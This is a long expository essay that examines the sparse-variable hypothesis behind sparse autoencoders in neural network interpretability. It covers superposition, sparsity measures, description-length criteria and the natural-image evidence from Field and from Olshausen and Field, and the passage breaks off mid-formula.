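# The sparse-variable hypothesis and the search for features in neural networks

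## The hypothesis and the argument built on it

The sparse-variable hypothesis is the claim that many of the variables that describe the natural world are inactive most of the time. A random spot in a random photograph almost certainly shows no dog's head, and probably no horizontal edge or curve either, so the variable "there is a dog's head here" is zero at nearly every spot in nearly every picture. Similarly, most of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model reads do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. These examples come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small neural networks by researchers at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic.

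Such variables are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly. A photograph of a dog is a grid of brightness values, and no entry in the grid stands for "dog", even though the dog partly determines those values.

The idea comes from vision research. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) attributed "sparse structure" to natural images, meaning that a few descriptors from a much larger set are enough to represent any one image. Some 25 years later, researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, turned the idea into practical advice to search inside a network for a long list of items, only a few of which are active at once. The argument for this advice relies on the hypothesis together with assumptions about what networks learn, how they store it and what a search procedure can find.

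### Activation vectors, features and dictionaries

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input (in a language model, for each token), a layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons therefore represents each token as a point in a 512-dimensional space. People can't understand such a space as a whole, so the first step is to break it into parts they can understand separately.

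A network's obvious parts are its neurons. Ideally, an image classifier would have one neuron for red, another for left-facing curves and another for dog snouts. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and you learn very little about the input from seeing one fire.

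Such neurons were common in that model. Adam Jermyn, one of the Anthropic authors, rated how well he could interpret samples from 162 neurons and learned directions, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant he could not form a guess about what it stood for, while the median for samples from learned directions was 12. Only one person rated the samples, and they came from one tiny model, but the gap is hard to attribute to personal taste.

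Neurons might make poor units for several reasons. One is that in some parts of a network, the individual coordinates have no special status. An example is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues give the reasoning for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read it are multiplied by the inverse, the network computes exactly what it did before, although the coordinates now hold different numbers. The meaning of the vectors therefore cannot depend on the choice of coordinates.

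In other layers an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Even there, the network may have more features than neurons and may store them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it is the favoured explanation in most of the literature.

But neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. The Anthropic team trained networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures. *Towards Monosemanticity* explains how with a small calculation. Suppose text comes in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and splits its probability equally among three tokens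 the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will favour the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

So researchers turned from neurons to directions. A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and a single neuron is just the special case in which the pattern involves one of them. The best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". If properties correspond to directions in general, then an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum:

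x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f measures how strongly that direction is present on this input, and b is a constant offset. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions is overcomplete, so it can describe the same point in many ways. On a flat map, east and north are enough to reach any point, and there is only one way to combine them to get there. If you add northeast as a third direction, you can reach the point one step east and one step north by taking one step in each of those directions, about 1.41 steps northeast, or any number of mixtures. If you must use as few directions as possible, the answer is northeast alone. Sparsity narrows the choice in the same way in a space of 512 dimensions, and without it, the choice of weights would be arbitrary.

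The dictionary is supposed to contain features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. It is hard to define them more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people can understand would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might well use but for which nobody yet has a concept. They settled, without much conviction, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

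Many papers also use the word "feature" for whatever their method returns, which assumes that the method worked. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, distinguish "network features", the unknown directions that the network uses, from "dictionary features", the learned ones. A plainer name for a dictionary feature is "dictionary unit", meaning one learned direction together with its activation. Cunningham and colleagues want every network feature to have a dictionary unit close to it, but a dictionary could meet this goal and still contain thousands of units that match no network feature.

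### The passage in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues cite a "long-standing hypothesis" that "many natural latent variables in the world are sparse", and refer the reader to the section "Why Sparseness?" in a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. They concede that their understanding of the features in language models is limited, but describe the known examples as "suggestive of highly sparse variables". They add that, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a large set of sparse features could fit as directions into a space of fewer dimensions. For these reasons, they look for a decomposition that is both sparse and overcomplete.

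These claims are carefully worded and fairly modest. The claim about the world is stated as a hypothesis, with a citation. The claim about language models rests on a handful of examples that may not be typical, because a feature that fires on one rare kind of text is much easier to notice and name than one that is slightly active everywhere. The claim about directions is only about what is possible.

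*Toy Models of Superposition* cannot supply the missing evidence for sparsity, because its experiments assume it. The networks were trained on synthetic data in which each variable was zero with a probability S, chosen by the experimenters, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. To justify using sparse data, Elhage and colleagues cite the same "Why Sparseness?" section. Their experiments can therefore show only what a small network does if its features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues also describe it as "very unclear" how far the results generalise to real networks.

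Bricken and colleagues also slightly change the idea they borrow. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper is about how economically one can describe an image with a well-chosen set of descriptors, while Bricken and colleagues write about variables in the world. An economical description might use those variables, or it might just be a convenient code.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion while saying little about the world. They start from polysemantic neurons and suppose that superposition causes them. Superposition is only useful if features are sparse, since otherwise overlapping directions would constantly interfere with each other. So if networks use superposition, their features must be sparse, and a search for sparse combinations of directions may find them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also presents the history this way, going from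 the superposition hypothesis to the tool for finding features.

This version would still hold if most of the world's variables turned out to be dense. Its weakness is that it starts from polysemantic neurons, which do not by themselves establish superposition. As the example with four kinds of text shows, a neuron can respond to a mixture without superposition, and in that case the inference to sparse features fails.

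### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument that begins with the world looks like this:

1. Many natural latent variables are sparse.
2. A trained network represents those variables, and they stay sparse inside it.
3. The network stores them as directions in its activation space, and there are more of these directions than dimensions.
4. A procedure that seeks a sparse code recovers those directions.

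Therefore, one should search a network's activation vectors for a sparse, overcomplete dictionary.

The first premise is about photographs, sounds and texts, and one can investigate it without training a language model. The second is about learning. Training rewards a network for good predictions, and a variable can be real and sparse but useless for predicting the next token. The third combines two claims that people often conflate: that features are directions, and that they outnumber the dimensions. The fourth is mostly mathematical. Cunningham and colleagues cite both experiments and theory as evidence that a search of this kind can recover the directions that generated the data, but this depends on conditions that somebody has to check.

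Later papers have largely kept the same premises. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from concepts that are linear directions and far outnumber the dimensions, and assumes that only a few are active at once. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) still hypothesizes that each input typically shows only a few of the many possible features, and uses this to explain why superposition works.

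Any of the four premises can be false while the other three are true. This is easiest to show with the fourth, but that requires describing the procedure first.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this for activation vectors, by way of a single hidden layer in which few units are active. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the hidden layer is usually much wider than the input. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

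f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from an activation vector x and multiplies the result by a matrix E, which gives one score per dictionary unit. It then adds each unit's constant, an entry of c, to that unit's score, and the function ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A negative constant acts as a threshold, keeping the unit at exactly zero unless the input matches its pattern well enough. The list f holds the resulting activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by its unit's direction, sums the results and adds b back. The directions are the columns of D, the dictionary.

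Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, which penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. This term alone is not enough to find features. The activation vectors in *Towards Monosemanticity* come from 512 neurons whose outputs are never negative, so 512 dictionary units could each copy one neuron and reach zero error, but they would be as polysemantic as the neurons they copied.

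The second term, known as the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of activation. It keeps a unit inactive unless activating the unit reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Minimizing the penalty alone would set every activation to zero. The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The directions must keep length 1 because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, making them longer and the activations correspondingly smaller would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

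Olshausen and Field had already used a loss function with these two parts for images in 1996. Their method found each image's coefficients by gradual adjustment, whereas the encoder computes them in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simpler encoder partly for its speed, since they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover information that the network itself cannot access.

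Neither term in the autoencoder's loss measures whether a unit means something or whether the network uses it. Because training doesn't take into account a unit's effect on the network's output, Bricken and colleagues can use that effect afterwards as an independent check.

For example, suppose a network stores "this token is *the*" and "this text is about physics" as two separate directions at right angles, and that the first three premises hold. On the word "the" in a physics text, both features are active, say with strength 1 each. An accurate dictionary would use two units and incur a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a spare unit that points halfway between the two directions, as northeast lies between north and east, can reproduce the same vector with that unit alone, at strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with a unit for "*the* in physics", although by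 assumption the network has no such feature.

Something like this may happen in practice. One of the larger dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity* has over a hundred units that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be pushing too hard towards sparsity. They also offer another explanation, which they believe is at least partly true, that these units are real features. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add up the predictions that go with each, while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics texts would let it predict the next noun more sharply. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network has, notes that its count can be wrong if the autoencoder splits one feature into several units or misses features entirely.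 Either the network's own divisions or the penalty could produce a long list of tidy, rarely active units, so finding such a list doesn't show which was responsible.

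## What it means for a variable to be sparse

We need a more exact definition of "inactive most of the time" before we can test whether variables fit it. We can start with a table that has one row for each input and one column for each variable. For a language model, the rows would be tokens and the columns would be variables such as "refers to Martin Luther King". Each cell holds the variable's value on that input, with zero meaning inactive.

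A variable has lifetime sparseness if its column is zero in most rows, and an input has population sparseness if most variables are zero in its row. Both terms come from neuroscience, where the columns are neurons and the rows are usually pictures. The sparse-variable hypothesis is about lifetime sparseness, whereas a search for "a few active items at once" is about population sparseness.

If a variable counts as active whenever it is non-zero, the average number of active variables per input, known as L0, is the sum of the variables' probabilities of being active. With 10,000 variables that are each active 1% of the time, L0 is 100. With a million such variables, it is 10,000, far more than a layer of 512 neurons could represent separately. So when there are very many variables, their probabilities of being active must be very small for each input to have only a few active ones.

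The average number of active variables also doesn't show how much that number varies between inputs. If the 10,000 variables are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, nearly every input has between 70 and 130 active ones. If they all switch on together, 99% of inputs have none and 1% have all 10,000, although each variable is just as sparse.

Suppose instead that the same five variables out of 100 are active on every input. Every row is then sparse, but five columns are never zero and the other 95 are always zero. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno call this pseudosparseness in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (2021). They measure it as the average correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli, which is 0 if each stimulus excites a new random set of neurons and 1 if the set never changes. In recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, this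 correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. They suggest, based on a model, that pseudosparseness occurs because neurons differ in how much they fire spontaneously.

### Measures of sparseness

L0 is the easiest measure to understand, but it treats a value of 0.0001 the same as a value of 100. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) call it "completely inappropriate" when there is noise, because noise makes nearly everything slightly non-zero. The usual remedy is to set a threshold, but the result then depends partly on the threshold. For example, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a unit as active only if it produces more than a set number of spikes (4 for its recorded data). Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem because their units are often exactly zero, but the encoder's ReLU function produces those zeros,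 so they are not evidence that the underlying variable is ever zero.

L0 also does not depend on the length of the list. It is 65 whether 65 of 1,000 units are active or 65 of 25,000, although the second case is much sparser. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, including that adding zeros to a list should raise its sparseness and that duplicating the whole list should leave its sparseness unchanged. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, met all six. It is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when one value makes up almost the entire total.

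Neuroscientists often use the Treves–Rolls index instead. For a list of responses r, it is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

For a variable that is either 0 or 1, the index equals the probability of being active, so a low value means the variable is sparse. The index also works for graded responses, and *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists as one advantage that it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It measures lifetime sparseness when applied to a column and population sparseness when applied to a row. Some papers use Vinje and Gallant's rescaled version, in which 0 means dense and 1 means sparse. The index is meant for firing rates, which are never negative. If a variable's positive and negative values cancel out, its mean is zero and it looks perfectly sparse even if it is dense.

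The other common measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Fourth powers give great weight to rare, large values. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) proposed kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code. To see why, take a variable that is zero except with probability p, and that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² when it is active. The average of its square is pσ², and the average of its fourth power is 3pσ⁴. Therefore

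kurtosis = 3pσ⁴ / (pσ²)² = 3/p

A variable that is always active (p = 1) has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a Gaussian. The kurtosis rises to 20 at p = 0.15 and 300 at p = 0.01. Many papers subtract 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero, which would make these last two values 17 and 297.

The formula can't be used in reverse to infer from a variable's kurtosis how often it is zero. A Laplace variable, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, has a kurtosis of 6 and is practically never exactly zero. A variable that is exactly zero half the time and Gaussian otherwise has the same kurtosis. Even a variable with a much higher kurtosis may almost never be exactly zero. For example, a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 294, but it is usually close to zero and practically never exactly zero.

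Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998), in *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments*, call a distribution sparse if most of it is concentrated around zero and the rest extends much farther out. Exponential distributions count as sparse under this definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks' input variables were sparse in a stricter sense, because each was exactly zero with a chosen probability. High kurtosis in natural data directly supports the claim that variables are sparse in the looser sense, but it supports the stricter claim only with an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution.

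The table compares the measures on some simple variables. The Treves–Rolls values use absolute values, so that signs don't cancel.

| Variable | Share of time non-zero | Treves–Rolls index | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, on 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98 |
| 0 or 1, on 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.99 | 98 |
| 0 or 1, on half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Active 1% of the time, Gaussian when active | 0.01 | 0.006 | 300 |
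| Laplace | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and a maximum | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |

The first two variables have the same kurtosis because kurtosis depends on distance from the mean, not from zero. A variable that is nearly always on therefore scores as high as one that is nearly always off.

Lifetime kurtosis, which is computed for each variable separately, is also a poor guide to population sparseness. Willmore and Tolhurst (2001), in *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes*, applied several biologically inspired coding schemes to visual input and found that the two were uncorrelated. Their three measures of population sparseness agreed closely, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the result. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, which respond to small oriented stripes, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Principal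 components analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most, produced the codes with the highest population sparseness.

Kurtosis divides out each variable's own variance, so it doesn't measure how large a variable is compared with the others on the same input. In a principal components code, a few components have most of the variance, and they probably have the largest magnitudes for every image. This would be the kind of population sparseness that Lehky and colleagues call pseudosparse.

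The two kinds of sparsity can still agree in practice. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* compared them in awake monkeys and found them similar, with about 0.5% of the recorded neurons reaching at least half their maximum response to a given natural image. But researchers need to check that the two agree. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) say that earlier work implicitly treated them as interchangeable. They include in this the 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field that interpretability researchers cite for the hypothesis.

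### Rare, independent, low-dimensional, sparsely connected

Several other properties often accompany sparseness, and people sometimes mistake them for it.

A sparse variable has a resting value that it takes most of the time. A temperature between 41.2 and 41.3 °C is a rare event in most places, but temperature is not sparse, because it has no resting value. Whether a variable is sparse also depends on the data. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but it would make up nearly all the tokens of an Arabic newspaper.

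Sparse also doesn't mean independent. "There is a left ear here" and "there is a right ear here" are both sparse in photographs and strongly related, whereas two independent Gaussian variables are both dense. The confusion comes from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. As Blais and colleagues explain, a mixture of independent non-Gaussian signals is closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. For example, the sum of two independent variables with equal variance and a kurtosis of 300 has a kurtosis of only 151.5. One can therefore look for the original signals in directions with high kurtosis. This works if the data consist of independent signals, but Blais and colleagues doubted that natural images quite do, because different versions of the method gave different answers.

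Field distinguishes compact codes from sparse-distributed codes, which shows how being sparse differs from being low-dimensional. A compact code, such as principal components, describes the input with fewer numbers while keeping the error as small as possible. A sparse-distributed code doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. Its units are all equally likely to respond across the full set of images, but each responds to only a small fraction of them. For example, points on a flat sheet in a room have a compact description with two coordinates, both of which are nearly always active. Ten thousand independent variables that are each on 1% of the time have no compact description of this kind, because each varies in its own direction.

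Sparse connectivity describes a network's wiring, not its activity. If every neuron in a network has only three inputs, all the neurons could still fire all the time. Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, used a model to show that random wiring can produce selective neurons and a sparse population response, so sparse activity is not evidence of a specially designed circuit.

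### Some hard cases

A variable for references to one named person, such as King, is a very clear example of sparsity because it is zero on almost every token. But someone must still decide whether "he" counts when it refers to King, and whether the rest of a paragraph about him counts. A broad rule might make the variable nonzero on a hundred times as many tokens.

A variable that records whether it is day or night is dense. Each value occurs about half the time, neither is the default, and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. The observer can choose which value of any two-valued variable to call zero. For example, "does not refer to Martin Luther King" contains the same information as "refers to Martin Luther King", but it is on almost always.

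Air temperature has no natural "off" value. Suppose it averages 10 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The Treves–Rolls index is then 0.80 in Celsius, 0.97 in Fahrenheit and almost exactly 1 in kelvins, so it depends on the temperature scale. Kurtosis is the same in all three scales, and for air temperature it will usually be unremarkable.

Position in a text is also dense, since every token has a position and all positions are about equally common in texts of equal length. But "this is the first token" and "this is the 57th token" are both sparse. In texts of 128 tokens, each is true for 0.8% of tokens.

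"This text is French" is harder to classify. If 1% of documents are French, the variable is on for about 1% of tokens, so it is sparse by any of the measures above. But it never changes within a document. It stays on throughout a French novel, and the network needs to combine it with everything else in the text. The usual measures ignore the order of the tokens, so they treat "French" like a variable that is on for a random 1% of tokens. That is fine for measuring how often two variables interfere with each other, but not for measuring how much new information each token brings.

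### Dense variables in sparse form

The example of position points to a much bigger difficulty, which is that a dense variable like temperature can be replaced with many sparse ones. Suppose we divide the range of temperatures into 100 equally likely intervals and give each interval its own variable, which is on when the temperature falls inside it. Each variable is on 1% of the time, and exactly one is on at any moment, so the new list is sparse by lifetime and by population. The only information lost is where the temperature falls within its interval. Narrower intervals lose less and make the variables even sparser.

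Anyone can do this to any dense quantity, so every possible world has a description in sparse variables.

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A brain could represent a quantity with one unit whose state varies with the value, or with many units that each stand for one value. *Connectionist value units* (Barnden, 1986) compares the two. With one unit per value, several candidate values can be active at once, but each unit's connections must be learned or copied separately, even though they all need much the same settings. A network that had learned what to do at 20.1 °C would have to learn it again at 20.4 °C. A network might still adopt a sparse code despite this duplication. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) mentions a vision model with about ten neurons for curves of different orientations, though two numbers could have represented the angle.

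It is just as easy to make sparse variables look dense. For example, a simple rotation of the axes can turn 100 independent variables, each with a kurtosis of 300, into 100 equally weighted mixtures, each with a kurtosis of about 6. The rotation loses no information, but it removes nearly all the sparseness from the individual coordinates.

The hypothesis is therefore meaningful only with a rule about which coordinates are allowed. At least four such rules are possible, and each has a drawback.

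### Which coordinates to allow

One option is to allow only linear, additive descriptions, in which the data are weighted sums of the variables' directions, as in dictionary learning. If a network stores temperature along a single direction, this rule prevents temperature from being split into narrow intervals. That direction already reproduces temperature by varying in strength, and no weighted sum of the coordinates is on between 20.1 and 20.3 °C and off everywhere else. If the network stores temperature along a curve through many dimensions, intervals can again be represented as separate directions.

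The rule depends on features being directions, which is part of what the argument should establish. It also suits activation vectors better than it suits the world. In a photograph, a dog in front of a sofa hides part of the sofa instead of adding its brightness to the sofa's. Even when light does add up, the sums change if the camera records the logarithm of brightness. For words, it isn't obvious what adding would mean.

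Another option is to require the variables to be statistically independent. This rules out the 100 intervals, because if one is on, the other 99 must be off. But it also rules out many good variables, since dogs often appear with leads and every bird is an animal. Independence also allows some strange variables. If we divide the temperature range into 128 equally likely intervals and number them from 0 to 127 in binary, the seven digits are independent of each other. Yet each digit is on half the time, and the fifth, for example, doesn't seem like a natural variable.

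A more physical rule would accept variables that are causally separate, meaning that one can change each without changing the others, and that each change has its own effects. Temperature intervals fail this rule because switching one on switches another off, whereas an editor can remove King's name from a sentence and leave the rest alone. But such experiments are mostly impossible for the weather.

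Interventions are easy inside a network, but we still have to choose coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment, which assigns parts of the network to each of the algorithm's variables, and a function that translates their values. If any function is allowed, testing whether the network implements the algorithm is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that under mild conditions any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network, and even networks with random weights scored nearly perfectly in its experiments. It suggests restricting the translation to linear functions if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

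### The shortest description

The last candidate uses complexity itself as the criterion. The best of several equally accurate descriptions is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. In the French example, if there are 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, coding "French or not" separately for every token takes about 80,800 bits, while coding it once per document takes about 81.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending activation vectors to a friend by sending the dictionary once, and then, for each token, the names and strengths of the active units. With D units in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

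L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary usually allows a smaller L0, but each name gets longer, so it is possible to be too sparse.

Ayonrinde and colleagues take a published autoencoder for one layer of the language model GPT-2. It has 25,000 units and an L0 of 65, and with 7 bits per strength its description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this, but they appear to have mistakenly multiplied the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits needed to identify the entry. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. This is still longer than the autoencoder's description, even without counting the impossibly large dictionary.

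The comparison with raw coordinates is less reliable. Ayonrinde and colleagues admit that it is slightly unfair because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variance, but this matters more than "slightly" suggests. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian data, a dense code allowed the same error needs at most about 1.9 bits per coordinate in theory, or roughly 1,470 bits in total. The autoencoder uses 1,405 bits, which better coding could also reduce, so these figures don't show which code is really shorter. Nor do they establish Ayonrinde and colleagues' proposed explanation that the compression works because the true features are sparse.

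Their results on images of handwritten digits are more persuasive. They trained autoencoders of many sizes to the same error and compared the description lengths. The shortest description used strokes that several digits could share. Denser codes used small fragments, and sparser ones used units that looked like whole digits from the training set. Minimizing description length therefore selected the parts that a person would probably pick, which minimizing L0 would not have done.

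Description length also gives a rule for when to split features into more specific units, such as the one for "*the* in physics". Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one unit for each, or three units for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0. If the features are independent, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input, so it is better not to split. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, splitting is better because it reduces the description length to 0.685 bits.

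These bit counts depend on coding every unit separately. The two units and the three units determine each other exactly, so a coder that could exploit the relations between units would need the same number of bits either way. Ayonrinde and colleagues code units separately because people can only understand a large dictionary if they can understand its units one at a time. But this restriction makes their criterion partly a restatement of the independence rule. By their criterion, the 100 temperature intervals are worse than a single variable with 100 values, because they take 8.1 bits per reading when coded separately and the single variable takes 6.6. The seven binary digits are no worse than one variable with 128 values, since both take exactly 7 bits.

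The criterion has had mixed results on neural networks. Anthropic's researchers first tried it on synthetic data, adding up the information in the dictionary and in the activations. The best trade-off between information and error occurred when the dictionary had the true number of features, and they thought the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". But when Bricken and colleagues tried a language model, total information did not generally correlate with sparseness or with how interpretable the units seemed. A dictionary with hundreds of active units per token and a small error could have less total information than a sparser one with a larger error. They stopped using total information as a guide and relied on a mixture of other signals, including their own inspection of the units.

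Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count toward a description's length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has separate penalties for the remaining error, for the active coefficients and for using a dictionary direction at all, and changing their weights can change which description scores best. Nobody can search every possible description, so in practice the "shortest" one is the shortest that anyone has tried.

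A new kind of candidate can therefore overturn the ranking. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) grouped directions into blocks. Few blocks could be active on any input, but there was no penalty for using several directions within an active block. On the vision model DINOv3, this gave shorter descriptions than autoencoders with single directions, and the concepts it found typically had two to four dimensions. If this result holds up, the variables that are off most of the time are small groups of coordinates, and the coordinates within a group can be as dense as temperature whenever the group is active.

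## The evidence from natural images

Some of the earliest evidence for the hypothesis came from comparing codes for photographs. A code here is a set of patterns used to describe a picture by how strongly each pattern is present. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) tried different codes on six black-and-white photographs from England and Greece, none of which showed buildings or roads. He wanted to find which code would concentrate a picture in the fewest strong responses.

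No code is sparse for every kind of picture, as Field shows with two artificial images. The first has dots at a random 1% of positions, so 99% of its pixel values are zero. A Fourier transform builds a picture from striped waves that extend across the whole image, and it needs nearly all of them to represent the dots. The second image is the sum of ten such waves. Its Fourier transform has 10 non-zero numbers out of 65,536, but a large share of its pixels are non-zero.

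Natural photographs could fall anywhere between these extremes, so Field used a family of patterns that spans them. A Gabor function is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. A patch with many stripes is large and responds to a narrow range of frequencies, like a wave, while a patch with hardly more than one stripe is small and responds to a broad range, like a dot. The width of this range, or bandwidth, is measured in octaves, and one octave is a doubling of frequency. Field kept the number of patterns in each code roughly equal to the number of pixels, so that no code had the advantage of extra patterns. He then calculated how much of the total energy (the sum of the squared responses) came from the strongest 1%, 5% or 20% of responses.

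These shares were highest for bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, except possibly in one of the six photographs. Cells in the visual cortex of mammals have similar bandwidths. Field also designed the code so that patterns of every size had about the same average energy. The strong responses should therefore come from different patterns in different pictures, unlike in pseudosparse codes, where the same few units give most of the strong responses in every picture.

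Field called his sample extremely small and said it could not prove anything. He was also reluctant to describe the cells as feature detectors. His measure favours patterns that capture a lot of the variation in brightness, and he had not considered which objects or events matter to an animal.

In his 1994 study, Field used 55 calibrated scenes and measured kurtosis instead of shares of energy. Kurtosis was also highest when the bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to the particular six photographs he had used. But Field compared only codes he had designed himself, and the best of these might be far from the best possible code.

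### Why principal components miss edges

Principal components analysis derives patterns from images by finding the directions of greatest variance. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field applied it to 8×8-pixel patches from natural scenes. The 64 resulting patterns spread across the whole patch, and most looked nothing like the patterns that cortical cells respond to.

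Principal component analysis fails because it only uses correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations determine how strong each wave in the picture is, but not its phase, meaning where its peaks and troughs lie. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up. Shifting each wave by a random amount removes the edges but leaves the correlations unchanged. Olshausen and Field note that images with randomized phases give principal components that look identical to those of natural images.

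In their other 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field demonstrate this with a picture of squiggly lines. They collected the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then synthesized a new picture to match them. The new picture did not reproduce the lines, but one that matched the statistics of 3×3 blocks of pixels did. It takes at least three points to show that points lie along a line, since any two points do.

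Principal components analysis can fail to identify the variables underlying sparse data. Suppose two independent sparse variables have equal variance and are plotted on perpendicular axes. Most points lie near one of the axes, so the points form a cross. But the variance is the same in every direction, so principal components analysis cannot distinguish the arms of the cross from any other pair of perpendicular directions. Kurtosis can, because it is higher along the arms than between them.

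### The sparse coding algorithm

Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors are enough to describe any one image. They based this on the localized and compact distribution of energy in images, citing Field's 1994 study, and then designed an algorithm to search for the descriptors.

The algorithm treats a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns, which they call basis functions:

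I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a pattern as large as the patch, and the coefficient a says how strongly it is present. The patterns stay the same for all images, but the coefficients change from one image to the next. This is the same kind of sum as the one for activation vectors, with pixels in place of neurons. The algorithm minimizes the cost

E = ‖I − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …]

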